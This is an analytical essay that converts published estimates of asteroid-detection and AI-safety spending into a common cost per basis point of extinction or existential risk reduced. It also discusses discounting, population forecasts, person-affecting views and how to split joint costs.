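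A bad answer would matter less for the past search than the table suggests, because the search also protected people alive today from asteroids of 1 to 10 km. That protection cost about $3,700 per life, on Newberry's assumptions and a cost of $70 million, and its value doesn't depend on later risks. A bad answer would matter more for the remaining large asteroids. Finding those of 1 to 10 km costs about $1.5 million per life when only people alive today are counted, so the case for finding them depends more on future generations.

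### Whether the population will stay large

Thorstad also objects to assuming a steady population of 10 billion. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and the rate is below replacement level in most rich countries. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the global rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. If that number is 30 billion, the past search cost about $7 million per future life saved by preventing extinction.

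People who expect a larger population argue that groups with high birth rates will become a growing share of humanity, or that technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly even in those groups, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. These are good reasons to doubt a recovery in the next century or two, but much weaker evidence about the next million years. A small chance of recovery affects the average in the same way as a small chance of lasting safety.

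Low birth rates also make it more valuable to future generations to prevent disasters short of extinction. Thorstad cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden's chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025) on this point. If the population won't grow back to some natural ceiling, a war or famine that kills many people permanently removes their descendants too. Preventing such a disaster could then add a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as preventing extinction. This raises the value of finding asteroids of 1 to 10 km, which hit 300 times as often as larger ones on Ord's figures.

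Settling space wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Thorstad adapts a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts spreading through the galaxy within a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than a million spent on global health if later extinction risk is below 1.34% per century. If each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends people to the next star, the risk has to be below about 0.145% per century.

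### Whether possible people count

In all these figures, a life that never begins counts as a loss equal to the death of someone alive, an assumption many people reject. On *person-affecting* views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist can't be harmed. Extinction is then terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations adds little or nothing to the harm.

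Greaves and colleagues accept that the case for preventing extinction depends on this question. They also mention that some people give more weight to bad lives than to good ones, and that others fear future lives will be bad on the whole. Either view could make a long future something to avoid, and then the cost per future life saved wouldn't measure value.

Their main reply is that people with such views should still care most about the far future, because they can try to make it better instead of longer. That may be a good defense of longtermism, but it doesn't support asteroid surveys, which affect the quality of future lives very little.

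Someone who gives no weight to possible people can still think the Spaceguard Survey was excellent value, almost entirely because of impacts that humanity would survive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts 7.6 billion people alive today with an average of 32.5 years left to live, so they would lose 247 billion life-years if humanity went extinct now. The survey reduced extinction risk by 1 in 3 billion, which saves only about 80 of those life-years. If the survey cost $70 million, that is more than $800,000 per life-year. But on Newberry's figures, it also saved 19,000 people from smaller asteroids, or about 620,000 life-years, at little more than $110 each.

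When the assumed future population is very large, counting future people for less than people alive today changes the conclusion only if their weight is very close to zero. If a future life counts for a hundredth of a present one, the past search cost $210,000 per present-life equivalent assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, and $21 assuming 10¹⁸.

### Discounting

Economists usually give less weight to benefits the later they arrive, by a fixed percentage a year. Matheny's $2.50 per life-year involves no discounting. A constant rate of 5% a year would raise it to $200,000, because an endless future would then be worth only as much as the next 20 years. The table below applies several rates to the same programme, with 10 billion people alive at any time:

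| Discount rate per year | Years of future it leaves, in effect | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million | $2.50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $40,000 |
| 3% | 33 | $120,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $200,000 |

Even these costs are too low, because they are calculated as if the loss began today. If the impact is equally likely in any year of the century and the programme is paid for at the start, the cost is about $1 million per life-year at a 5% discount rate.

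Whether discounting is right depends on the reason for it. Discounting future money makes sense if people will be richer, because a given sum will be worth less to them. Greaves and colleagues argue that this doesn't apply to pain or happiness, which matter as much to a rich person as to a poor one. They ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years. Most people would presumably save the two, but discounting at 1% a year would make their suffering count for less than the one person's.

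The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* calls it fairly uncontroversial that welfare shouldn't count for less just because it comes later. But a footnote cites a survey in which only 38% of academic experts on discounting agreed. Among the rest, the median expert would discount welfare by 1% a year purely because it comes later. The torture example is a strong argument against such discounting, though evidently many specialists don't find it decisive.

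The possibility of extinction is a sounder reason to discount, since benefits can't reach people who never exist. For this reason, the Stern Review used a discount rate of 0.1% a year, which raises Matheny's figure to $4,000. Thorstad's objection from later risks is based on the same possibility, so an analyst should include either the discount or the objection, since applying both would count the danger twice.

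Newberry reports that governments commonly value a year of life at more than $100,000. By that standard, Matheny's programme is worth its cost at any discount rate up to about 2.5%. This assumes that an impact would certainly cause extinction and that the programme would prevent half of the harm. If the chance of extinction is 1% and the programme prevents 5% of the harm, as Newberry assumes, the cost is $4 million per life-year even at a discount rate of 0.1% a year.

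## Converting asteroid figures to cost per basis point

The cost per future life depends mostly on how many people will live in the future, which nobody knows. A cost per basis point leaves that number out by dividing the money spent by the fall in the probability of extinction, so someone who expects 10¹⁴ future lives and someone who expects 10⁴⁵ can use the same figure. On the published inputs, asteroid programmes cost between $4 trillion and $36 quadrillion per basis point. The figures are this high because the extinction risk from asteroids was always far below one basis point per century.

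### The AI Impacts estimate

The only published estimate of cost per basis point is from AI Impacts, in 2016. AI Impacts was ultimately interested in the extinction risk from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As a proxy for the cost of reducing that risk, it estimated the cost of defending against asteroids and climate change.

For asteroids, it assumed that an object over 10 km hits once in 100 million years, that defence costs $250 million a year, and that defence works half the time, a figure it took from Matheny. Over the 86 years from 2015 to 2100, that gives:

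Risk reduction = 86 × 1/100,000,000 × 0.5 = 0.00000043, or 0.000043%

Cost per basis point = $250 million × 0.0001 ÷ 0.00000043 = $58.1 billion a year

The $58.1 billion is an annual cost. Someone would have to pay it in each of the 86 years, for a total of $5 trillion. AI Impacts gave annual costs because a total would have required it to choose a discount rate. At 5% a year, the rate behind its climate figures, the payments are worth $1.1 trillion today.

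The $250 million annual budget is the largest of three "somewhat arbitrary" budgets in the National Research Council's *Optimal Approaches* (2010), a chapter of *Defending Planet Earth*. The council thought NASA would need it for less than a decade, but AI Impacts assumed it would continue until 2100. If spending fell after nine years to $10 million a year, the smallest of the three budgets, the total cost would be $3 billion instead of $21.5 billion, and the cost per basis point would be about $700 billion.

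A larger error makes the estimate too low. It uses the risk before any search, one impact in 100 million years, but counts spending from 2015, when NASA had already found nearly all the asteroids of this size. Using Ord's figure for the remaining risk, 1 in 150 million per century, raises the cost from $5 trillion to $750 trillion per basis point. The calculation also treats extinction as certain after such an impact, although AI Impacts calls it only probable and mentions that current technology may be unable to deflect so large an object.

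### How good a proxy asteroids are

The climate estimates vary widely with the choice of proxy. AI Impacts puts the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions at $1.3–3.5 trillion a year per basis point, and the cost of geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) at $1.1–11.4 billion a year. The highest figure is about 3,000 times the lowest. AI Impacts bases both estimates on a 0.01% chance over 200 years of "infinite impact", which is close to extinction but not the same. It also assumes that this chance falls in proportion to the chance of 6°C of warming.

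AI Impacts had reservations about applying these figures to superintelligence. The proxies may understate the cost, because people collect more data on measures that seem worthwhile. On the other hand, the asteroid figure covers a complete solution, including the last and least productive spending. Very little money had gone into the risk from superintelligence by 2016, so the first additional spending might have achieved much more per dollar.

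Some ways of reducing a risk may cost society nothing. Nuclear disarmament saves money on weapons, and AI developers could agree not to race each other. A price based on telescopes and spacecraft does not apply to measures like these. AI Impacts did not quantify its reservations about the proxy, so there is no way to adjust for them.

### The other studies on the same scale

None of the other asteroid studies gives a cost per basis point, but their inputs are enough to calculate one. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, for example, the past search cost $71 million and reduced extinction risk by 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 3 billion:

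Cost per basis point = $71 million × 0.0001 ÷ (3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) = $21 trillion

The next table does the same for the other studies. Its last column replaces the assumptions about extinction and warning with Matheny's, so that every 10 km impact causes extinction and the programme averts half of the risk:

| Programme | Cost | Reduction in extinction risk | Cost per basis point | With Matheny's assumptions |
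|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, a century of search and deflection | $20 billion | 1 in 2 million | $4 trillion | $4 trillion |
| AI Impacts, 2015–2100 | $21.5 billion | 1 in 2.3 million | $5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Past search, Greaves and MacAskill | $71 million | 1 in 3 billion | $21 trillion | $21 billion |
| Past search, Thorstad | $70 million | 1 in 6 billion | $42 trillion | – |
| Past search, Newberry | $600 million | 1 in 3 billion | $180 trillion | $180 billion |
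| Remaining 10 km asteroids, Newberry | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | $36 quadrillion | $36 trillion |

The figures in the first two rows are close, but neither is independent evidence for the other. AI Impacts took the 50% from Matheny, and both assume one impact in 100 million years. The only real difference is the programme's annual cost, which is $200 million in one and $250 million in the other.

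The published inputs also put the programmes in a misleading order. They imply that the search NASA paid for cost $21 trillion per basis point, about five times the $4 trillion for Matheny's hypothetical programme. With the same assumptions about extinction and warning, NASA's search was about 190 times cheaper. The gap between $4 trillion and $21 trillion mostly reflects different opinions about whether people could survive an impact.

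The same formula works for other risks. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of a 1 in 22,000 chance that a pandemic causes extinction this century. That comes to $55 trillion per basis point, which is more than the past asteroid search cost on their inputs but far less than searching for the remaining asteroids would cost. The pandemic figure is even less certain than the asteroid ones. The 1 in 22,000 averages two estimates from a set ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and the $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost.

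### Why nobody could buy a whole basis point

Before any search, the extinction risk from 10 km asteroids was 1 in 1 million per century on Matheny's inputs, which is 0.01 basis points. On Newberry's inputs, it was 1 in 150 million, or about 0.00007 basis points. A perfect programme could not have removed more than that. At those rates, the risk would take 10,000 years to add up to one basis point on Matheny's inputs, and 1.5 million years on Newberry's.

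Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion. This works out to $36 quadrillion per basis point, about 360 times the world's annual output, because finding them all would reduce existential risk by far less than one basis point.

Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, puts the current risk from 10 km asteroids even lower, at zero, because astronomers would already have found any on course to hit Earth. If so, further searching for them can't reduce extinction risk, and the cost per basis point is infinite. The $36 quadrillion figure is finite only because Ord allows for a small chance that the population models are wrong.

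Sources also disagree about how large an asteroid would have to be to end humanity. *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022) considers an object 100 km across instead of 10 km, and gives a 3–30% chance that one hits in the next billion years. That averages 0.00003 to 0.0003 basis points per century, a range that happens to include Newberry's figure. But the long-run average is a poor guide to the risk this century, since no known near-Earth asteroid is close to that size. For giant comets, the same study calculates a chance of 2.2 in a trillion over the next hundred years.

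The ceiling would be higher if smaller asteroids could cause extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, reports Ord's view that an impact by an object of 1 to 10 km is less likely to cause extinction than a larger one, but that extinction can't be ruled out. Ord puts the chance of such an impact before the search at 1 in 5,000 per century, or 2 basis points. If one in a thousand of these impacts caused extinction, they would add 0.002 basis points of extinction risk, 30 times Newberry's whole ceiling. The cost of the past search would then fall from $21 trillion to about $700 billion per basis point. Asteroids would pose a whole basis point of extinction risk only if at least half of these impacts killed everyone, which is hard to believe because they happen about every 500,000 years and the human lineage has probably lived through several.

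ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes together have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. That puts the limit at 1.1 basis points per century for asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and everything else in nature combined. Baum has warned that this limit could be too low for the modern world, because today's societies have weaknesses that earlier people didn't have. If it is roughly right, though, only human-made risks are large enough for anyone to reduce them by several basis points in a century.

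### What a basis point is worth to people alive today

Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves an expected 34,000 lives among 340 million Americans. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, that is worth $340 billion to them. Among all 8 billion people alive, it saves an expected 800,000 lives. That is worth $8 trillion at the American VSL, or $2.4 trillion at $3 million per life, which is roughly the global average if governments scale the VSL by income.

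The past search cost $71 million, or $21 trillion per basis point of extinction risk reduced. The protection against extinction was worth about $1.1 million to Americans, so the search cost about 60 times what it was worth to them. If every life is valued at the American figure, the protection was worth $27 million to everyone alive. On these inputs, the reduction in extinction risk alone doesn't justify the search for people now alive.

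Under Matheny's assumptions, however, the search cost $21 billion per basis point, which was a bargain even counting only the benefit to Americans. Even under those assumptions, searching for the remaining 10 km asteroids costs $36 trillion per basis point, several times what it is worth to everyone alive.

Smaller impacts make a much stronger case for the search. By Newberry's figures, the past search saved an expected 19,000 lives from asteroids 1 to 10 km across. At $10 million per life, that is worth $190 billion. If the deaths fell evenly across the world, about 800 of those lives would be American, and saving them would be worth $8 billion, over a hundred times the cost of the search.

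Others have valued protection from smaller impacts similarly. Walsh (2017), in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, describes Posner's example of a strike that kills 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, the loss is $3 quadrillion, and a 1 in 250,000 chance each year makes the expected loss $12 billion a year. At the same value per life, the expected loss from an impact that kills all 8 billion people once in 100 million years is only $160 million a year.

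The astronomer Martin Rees estimated that reducing asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year. Boslough explains that this assumes a billion deaths every few million years, a value of several million dollars per life, and a recovery costing ten years of world output. Posner's figure is $12 billion, mainly because he assumes far more frequent impacts. His frequency is too high, since in current models objects over 1 km hit Earth once every 570,000 to 660,000 years. Correcting it would lower his figure to about $5 billion.

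All these sums depend on the value of a life, and Boslough doubts that governments really pay millions to save one. In 2014, rescuers in the Mediterranean saved 100,000 migrants for about $120 million, and the European Union then reduced the funding. At roughly $1,000 per life, a basis point is worth only $800 million to everyone alive today. Boslough also sees the opposite difficulty, since someone could argue that the human race is worth more than the sum of its members, or even infinitely much. An infinite value would justify unlimited spending on any risk above zero.

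If we count 10¹⁴ future lives and value each at $10 million without discounting, reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth $100 quadrillion. Even searching for the remaining asteroids, at $36 quadrillion per basis point, would then be worth the cost, although bed nets would still save far more lives for the money.

### Dividing one cost between extinction and smaller impacts

The same telescopes find asteroids of every size, so reducing extinction risk has no separate cost. Newberry counts the full $600 million in both the extinction estimate and the estimate for smaller impacts. AI Impacts recognised that an ideal analysis would attribute only part of the cost to extinction risk, since concern about smaller and more frequent impacts probably drives most of the spending, but it didn't try to divide the cost.

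Accountants have several ways to divide a joint cost. They give very different answers for the $71 million search, here using Newberry's assumptions about impacts and warning:

| Way of dividing the cost | Charged to extinction | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Charge everything to extinction | $71 million | $21 trillion |
| In proportion to lives saved, with 10¹⁴ future lives | $45 million | $14 trillion |
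| In proportion to lives saved, present people only | $10,000 | $3 billion |
| Only the extra cost of finding 10 km asteroids | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Splitting the bill in proportion to lives saved makes the cost of a basis point depend on how many future people someone expects, which is the problem the unit was meant to avoid. The more people they expect, the larger the share of the bill that goes to extinction, and the more expensive a basis point becomes. If only present people count, every life saved costs the same $3,700 whatever threatens it. The $3 billion is that price multiplied by the 800,000 lives in a basis point, so it adds no information beyond the cost per life.

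The last row shows how much a government would have saved by ignoring extinction. The saving would have been close to zero, because a search for 90% of the asteroids over 1 km also finds the 10 km ones, which are the brightest. This fairly describes what happened in the 1990s and 2000s, but it doesn't mean the next reduction in extinction risk will be free.

A government deciding whether to fund a survey doesn't need to divide the cost among the benefits, because it can compare the total benefits with the full cost. The division matters to a funder who cares only about extinction. If nobody else will pay, that funder has to cover the full cost, and $21 trillion per basis point is the right figure. If a government will pay for the survey anyway because of smaller impacts, the funder's contribution buys no extra safety. If the contribution decides whether the survey happens, the relevant cost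 is the amount contributed, which can't be determined by a rule for dividing the cost.

### Putting a price on better information

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) also adds up benefits across several dangers. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that could seriously damage or destroy civilisation. Published values for preventing such a catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, so Barrett avoids putting a dollar value on lives. The method ranks measures by how much each dollar reduces the yearly probability of a catastrophe of any kind, and then works out how much research into the risks would be worth.

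Research is worth paying for until its cost cancels out the improvement it brings. At that point, the better option with the research bill added reduces risk no more cheaply than the option people would have chosen without research. Rearranged, this gives:

Value of research = cost of old choice × (risk reduction from new choice ÷ risk reduction from old choice) − cost of new choice

Suppose a funder plans to spend $10 billion on a measure that lowers the risk by 1 in a million. If research would reveal a different measure that costs the same but lowers the risk by 1.5 in a million, the research is worth up to $5 billion. The findings can't be known in advance, so Barrett averages the result over 10,000 simulated cases. This average is an upper limit on what to spend on research, because it assumes that research removes all uncertainty.

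Barrett's example compares two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion, which is the National Research Council's $250 million a year for 30 years. Storing a year of cheap food for 7 billion people costs $1.8 trillion. Each would remove somewhere between 10% and 90% of the risks it applies to. Tracking works only on bright asteroids, while food also helps after an impact by a dark comet or a nuclear war:

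| Dangers counted | Tracking, yearly risk reduction per dollar | Food, yearly risk reduction per dollar | Chance that food is the better buy | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | $400 million |
| The same, plus nuclear war | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 80% | $2 billion |

Counting nuclear war makes the same food stockpile about 50 times as cost-effective and reverses the ranking. An analyst who considered only asteroids would reject the stockpile, which would be right only if no other disaster could ruin harvests.

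Information is worth $400 million even though tracking is the better buy in 99.9% of cases, probably because the alternative is so large. In the one case in a thousand where food is the better buy, the funder would be spending $1.8 trillion, so even a modest improvement in value is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Over 30 years, tracking costs roughly $80 billion per basis point of catastrophe risk. That isn't comparable with the trillions per basis point of extinction risk, because Barrett counts any impact by an object over 1 km as a catastrophe, and such impacts are far more common than those that might kill everyone. Barrett offers the numbers only as an illustration, and they assume that 15% of the bright asteroids over 1 km are undiscovered. If only 5% were, the cost per basis point would be three times as high.

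The method can still help decide which uncertain asteroid inputs deserve more research. Learning whether people could survive a 10 km impact can't change the decision to fund the past search. It would rarely change a choice between spending on the remaining asteroids, at $36 trillion to $36 quadrillion per basis point, and pandemic preparation, at $55 trillion, because asteroid spending is cheaper only near the low end of its range. The same research would be much more useful to a government considering food stockpiles, because knowing how people would live through years of failed harvests would also help it prepare for nuclear war.

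## AI safety estimates on the same scale

Based on published inputs, AI safety work costs between about $2 million and $40 billion per basis point of risk removed, while asteroid programmes cost trillions for the same reduction. AI safety looks cheaper because people assume that the danger from AI is at least 50,000 times greater. They assume much less about what each dollar achieves than asteroid analysts do, and they have no measurements on which to base their estimates.

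Most of the AI figures cover existential risk, which includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control, while the asteroid figures cover only extinction. If one in ten AI existential catastrophes killed everyone, reducing extinction risk by a basis point would cost ten times as much as the figures below.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Few recent authors estimate the cost in dollars. Where they count researchers instead, the conversions below assume that a year of one person's work costs $70,000–150,000. That range comes from *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review that the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned.

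Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated what one more early-career researcher achieves. The inputs are a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe this century and a 5% cut in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles. The newcomer adds 1.7 years of average-quality work to a field total of about 15,000, and 30% of that work would not have happened otherwise:

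Share of risk removed = 5% × log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000) × 30% = 0.00025%

Risk reduction = 0.75% × 0.00025% = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸

The newcomer works for 3.6 years, at a cost of $250,000–540,000, so a basis point costs $1.4–2.9 billion.

The post attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was actually 25%. Hazem withdrew the attribution in May 2026. With 25%, the same calculation gives $41–88 million per basis point. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and 0.75% can still serve as a sceptical assumption.

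*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) covers the whole field, using estimates one person made in an afternoon. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 5%. In its low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering it by 1%. The arithmetic treats these reductions as percentage points, which gives a cost of $3.5–7.5 million per basis point in the middle case and $14–30 billion in the low case. If the reductions are instead shares of a 5% risk, both costs are 20 times higher. The two cases differ by a factor of 4,000 under either reading.

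For political spending, Eric Neyman estimated in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) that $85,000–105,000 would raise the chance of electing Bores, a candidate for the US Congress, by one percentage point. Neyman thought a win would lower existential risk by 2 basis points. One percentage point is therefore worth 0.02 basis points, which implies a cost of $4.3–5.3 million per basis point. *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025) rebuilt the model and criticised it for using single numbers instead of ranges. A range matters most for the 2 basis points, because past elections provide some evidence about votes and spending but none about how much one legislator changes the odds of catastrophe.

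The most detailed recent model measures cost in lost AI services, not dollars. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers an AI lab that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. The model covers the 18 months between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had in that time, and the lab does more of the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

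If the services over those 18 months were worth $500 billion, an invented figure, customers would lose $57.5 billion. That is $24 million per basis point in the first case and $52 million in the second. The risk estimates are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario.

### Earlier estimates

Greaves and MacAskill made the best-known calculation in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They assume that the chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point, which works out to $10 billion per basis point. They chose low values for both inputs, so they intend this figure as an upper limit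 on the cost. Expert estimates of the risk tend to fall between 1% and 10%, which would lower the cost to between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point. Even at $10 billion per basis point and with only 10¹⁴ future people, the spending would save a future life for $1, compared with $2,000 for the past asteroid search.

In *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a much larger programme, in which the US government would spend up to $400 billion over a decade on AI safety, pandemic defences and reducing nuclear risk. From Ord's estimates, they derive a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that the programme would lower this chance by at least 0.1 percentage points, at $40 billion per basis point. They consider a reduction of 0.5 points more reasonable, which gives $8 billion per basis point. Neither figure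 is a price for AI safety alone, because much of the money would go to pandemic defences and reducing nuclear risk.

They support the 0.1 points with a thought experiment, asking the reader to picture a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. This is a judgement about plausibility, though it seems a modest claim for $400 billion.

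The SoGive review estimates what AI safety research has achieved so far. It assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in the field for an average of three to seven years and have lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. The 0.01 figure reflects the author's view that the effect is "not completely insignificant". These inputs give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

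The review's estimate also depends heavily on the method of averaging. Its median price is $27 million per basis point of risk removed, but its mean is $94 billion, because the price is enormous in a few simulated cases where the research achieved almost nothing. A funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible should instead average the risk removed per dollar, which works out to about $7 million per basis point on the review's figures.

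The review reports that the default project in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities costs $8–20 billion and reduces risk by 0.6 percentage points. It converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point, but 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the correct figure is $133–333 million per basis point.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one more career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms, each a one-in-a-million existential risk, or about half a basis point in total. For a 30-year career, that works out to $4.3–9.2 million per basis point. The model assumes that the field has 350 people and that the benefit of adding one more is inversely proportional to the field's size. With the 1,100 people in Hazem's count, the cost per basis point roughly triples.

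| Estimate | Assumed risk | Assumed effect | Period | Kind | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazem, original | 0.75% | 5% cut per doubling of research | This century | Marginal | $1.4–2.9 billion |
| Hazem, corrected risk | 25% | Same | This century | Marginal | $41–88 million |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, middle case | Not stated | 50% chance of 5 points | 10 years | Average | $3.5–7.5 million |
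| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low case | Not stated | 1% chance of 1 point | 30 years | Average | $14–30 billion |
| Neyman | Not stated | 0.02 points if the candidate wins | Not stated | Marginal | $4.3–5.3 million |
| SoGive review, research so far | 7–30%, all causes | 0.01–2 points | Field's history | Average | $1.8 million–1.25 billion |
| Rethink Priorities | Not stated | 0.6 points for $8–20 billion | Next century | Average | $133–333 million |
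| *Microdooms averted* | Over 20% | 0.0049 points per career | Not stated | Marginal | $4.3–9.2 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill | At least 0.1% | 1% cut for $1 billion | This century | Average | At most $10 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1.85%, three causes | 0.1–0.5 points for $400 billion | 10 years | Average | $8–40 billion |

The periods are less comparable than they look. *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism* points out that cutting cumulative risk over the whole future by a basis point achieves much more than cutting a single century's risk by the same amount. Thorstad's objection about the risks in later centuries also applies here.

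Average and marginal prices also differ. A comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* objects to dividing the field's total effect by its headcount, because the first 500 people probably achieve well over half of what 1,000 would. Funding now looks likely to grow much faster than the field can use it. *AI safety philanthropic capital* implies that the field received about $220 million in 2025, and projects that donors will aim to give $6.84 billion a year, which the field could not fully absorb until 2033. The economist Charles Jones favours spending over $310 billion a year in the United States alone, according to Gilson (2026). A price of $5 million per basis point for the next donation is a very poor guide to what spending on that scale would achieve.

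### What a basis point is worth to a funder

In 2021 Linch Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where donors and researchers discuss how to do the most good, how much they would pay to remove 0.01% (one basis point) of existential risk. Zhang would pay $100 million if the estimate of the effect was reliable, would weakly oppose funding anything at $1 billion, and would firmly oppose it well above $10 billion. One respondent began at $50 million and settled on $25 million after imagining the trade in reverse, with funders losing the money and gaining the basis point. Another guessed that losing $2 billion of the movement's money would raise the risk from 10% to 10.13%, or about $154 million per basis point.

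Other people gave far higher answers because they were valuing the benefit, whereas Zhang was asking what else the same money could buy. The SoGive review attributes inflated valuations of projects to confusion between these two questions. The reviewer would pay $6,000 for good headphones if there were no alternative, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a basis point may be worth $20 billion to a funder who should still refuse to pay more than $100 million for it.

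| Break-even figure | Per basis point | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SoGive review, lower threshold | $5.4 million | Funders spend all their $3–15 billion and remove the whole risk of 7–30% |
| Zhang | $100 million–1 billion | Judgement about the grants available |
| SoGive review, upper threshold | About $3 billion | 10–100 million people work for 5–50 years to prevent a certain catastrophe |
| Another answer to Zhang | $3.5 billion | 700,000 present lives at $5,000 each |
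| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | Saving the world is worth $200 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley | $65 billion | American lives only, at $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year |
| The SoGive reviewer's answer to Zhang | At least $70 billion | Present and future people, discounted at 5% a year |

The review favours enthusiastically funding any project cheaper than its lower threshold and rejecting any project more expensive than its upper one. The upper threshold is a weak test, since even a vast effort employing tens of millions of people would remove more risk per dollar than a project that fails it. Based on their published inputs, all the asteroid programmes fail it by a factor of more than a thousand, and they also fail every other test in the table.

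### One example, with each input varied

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 5%, and $1 billion of safety work removes one thousandth of it:

Risk reduction = 5% × 1/1,000 = 0.005%, or half a basis point

Cost per basis point = $1 billion × 0.0001 ÷ 0.00005 = $2 billion

This is an average over the $1 billion. The next table makes each input ten times less favourable, then ten times more favourable:

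| Input changed | Less favourable | Cost per basis point | More favourable | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (5%) | 0.5% | $20 billion | 50% | $200 million |
| Share of the risk removed (0.1%) | 0.01% | $20 billion | 1% | $200 million |
| Cost ($1 billion) | $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| All three | – | $2 trillion | – | $2 million |

The formula only multiplies and divides, so an error of a factor of two in any input changes the result by a factor of two. But people know some inputs better than others. A funder can look up what a programme costs and can at least consult forecasters about the risk, but has no comparable source for the share of that risk the programme would remove.

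Assuming that $1 billion removes one thousandth of the risk is pessimistic by the standards of people who work on AI safety. Hazem assumes that each doubling of total research removes 5% of the risk. If so, and if research grows in proportion to spending, the field would have to spend about $70 billion before another $1 billion removed as little as one thousandth of the risk.

### Separating the size of the risk from the effect of spending

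The AI example costs $2 billion per basis point of existential risk reduction, which is about 11,000 times cheaper than the past asteroid search on Greaves and MacAskill's inputs.

Before the search, asteroids 10 km or wider had an estimated 1 in 150 million chance of causing extinction this century. A 5% risk from AI is 7.5 million times greater. The search removed 5% of the asteroid risk for $71 million, a rate of 70% per $1 billion, while $1 billion of AI safety spending in the example removes 0.1% of the AI risk. Asteroid spending therefore removed about 700 times as large a share of its risk per dollar. Because the AI risk is so much larger, the AI spending still removes about 11,000 times as much risk per dollar (7.5 million divided by 700).

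The next table does the same for the other asteroid programmes. "Matheny's assumptions" again means that every 10 km impact causes extinction and the programme averts half of the risk:

| Asteroid programme | Cost per basis point | How many times larger the AI risk is | How many times more of its risk asteroid spending removes per dollar | How many times cheaper AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past search, Greaves and MacAskill | $21 trillion | 7.5 million | 700 | 11,000 |
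| Past search, Matheny's assumptions | $21 billion | 75,000 | 7,000 | 11 |
| Matheny's own programme | $4 trillion | 50,000 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Remaining 10 km asteroids, Newberry | $36 quadrillion | 750 million | 42 | 18 million |
| Remaining 10 km asteroids, Matheny's assumptions | $36 trillion | 7.5 million | 420 | 18,000 |

In every row, asteroid spending is more effective than AI safety spending at reducing the risk it targets, often by a factor of hundreds. AI safety ranks higher only because there is so much more AI risk to reduce. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible therefore has no reason to accept the ranking, however good the research is.

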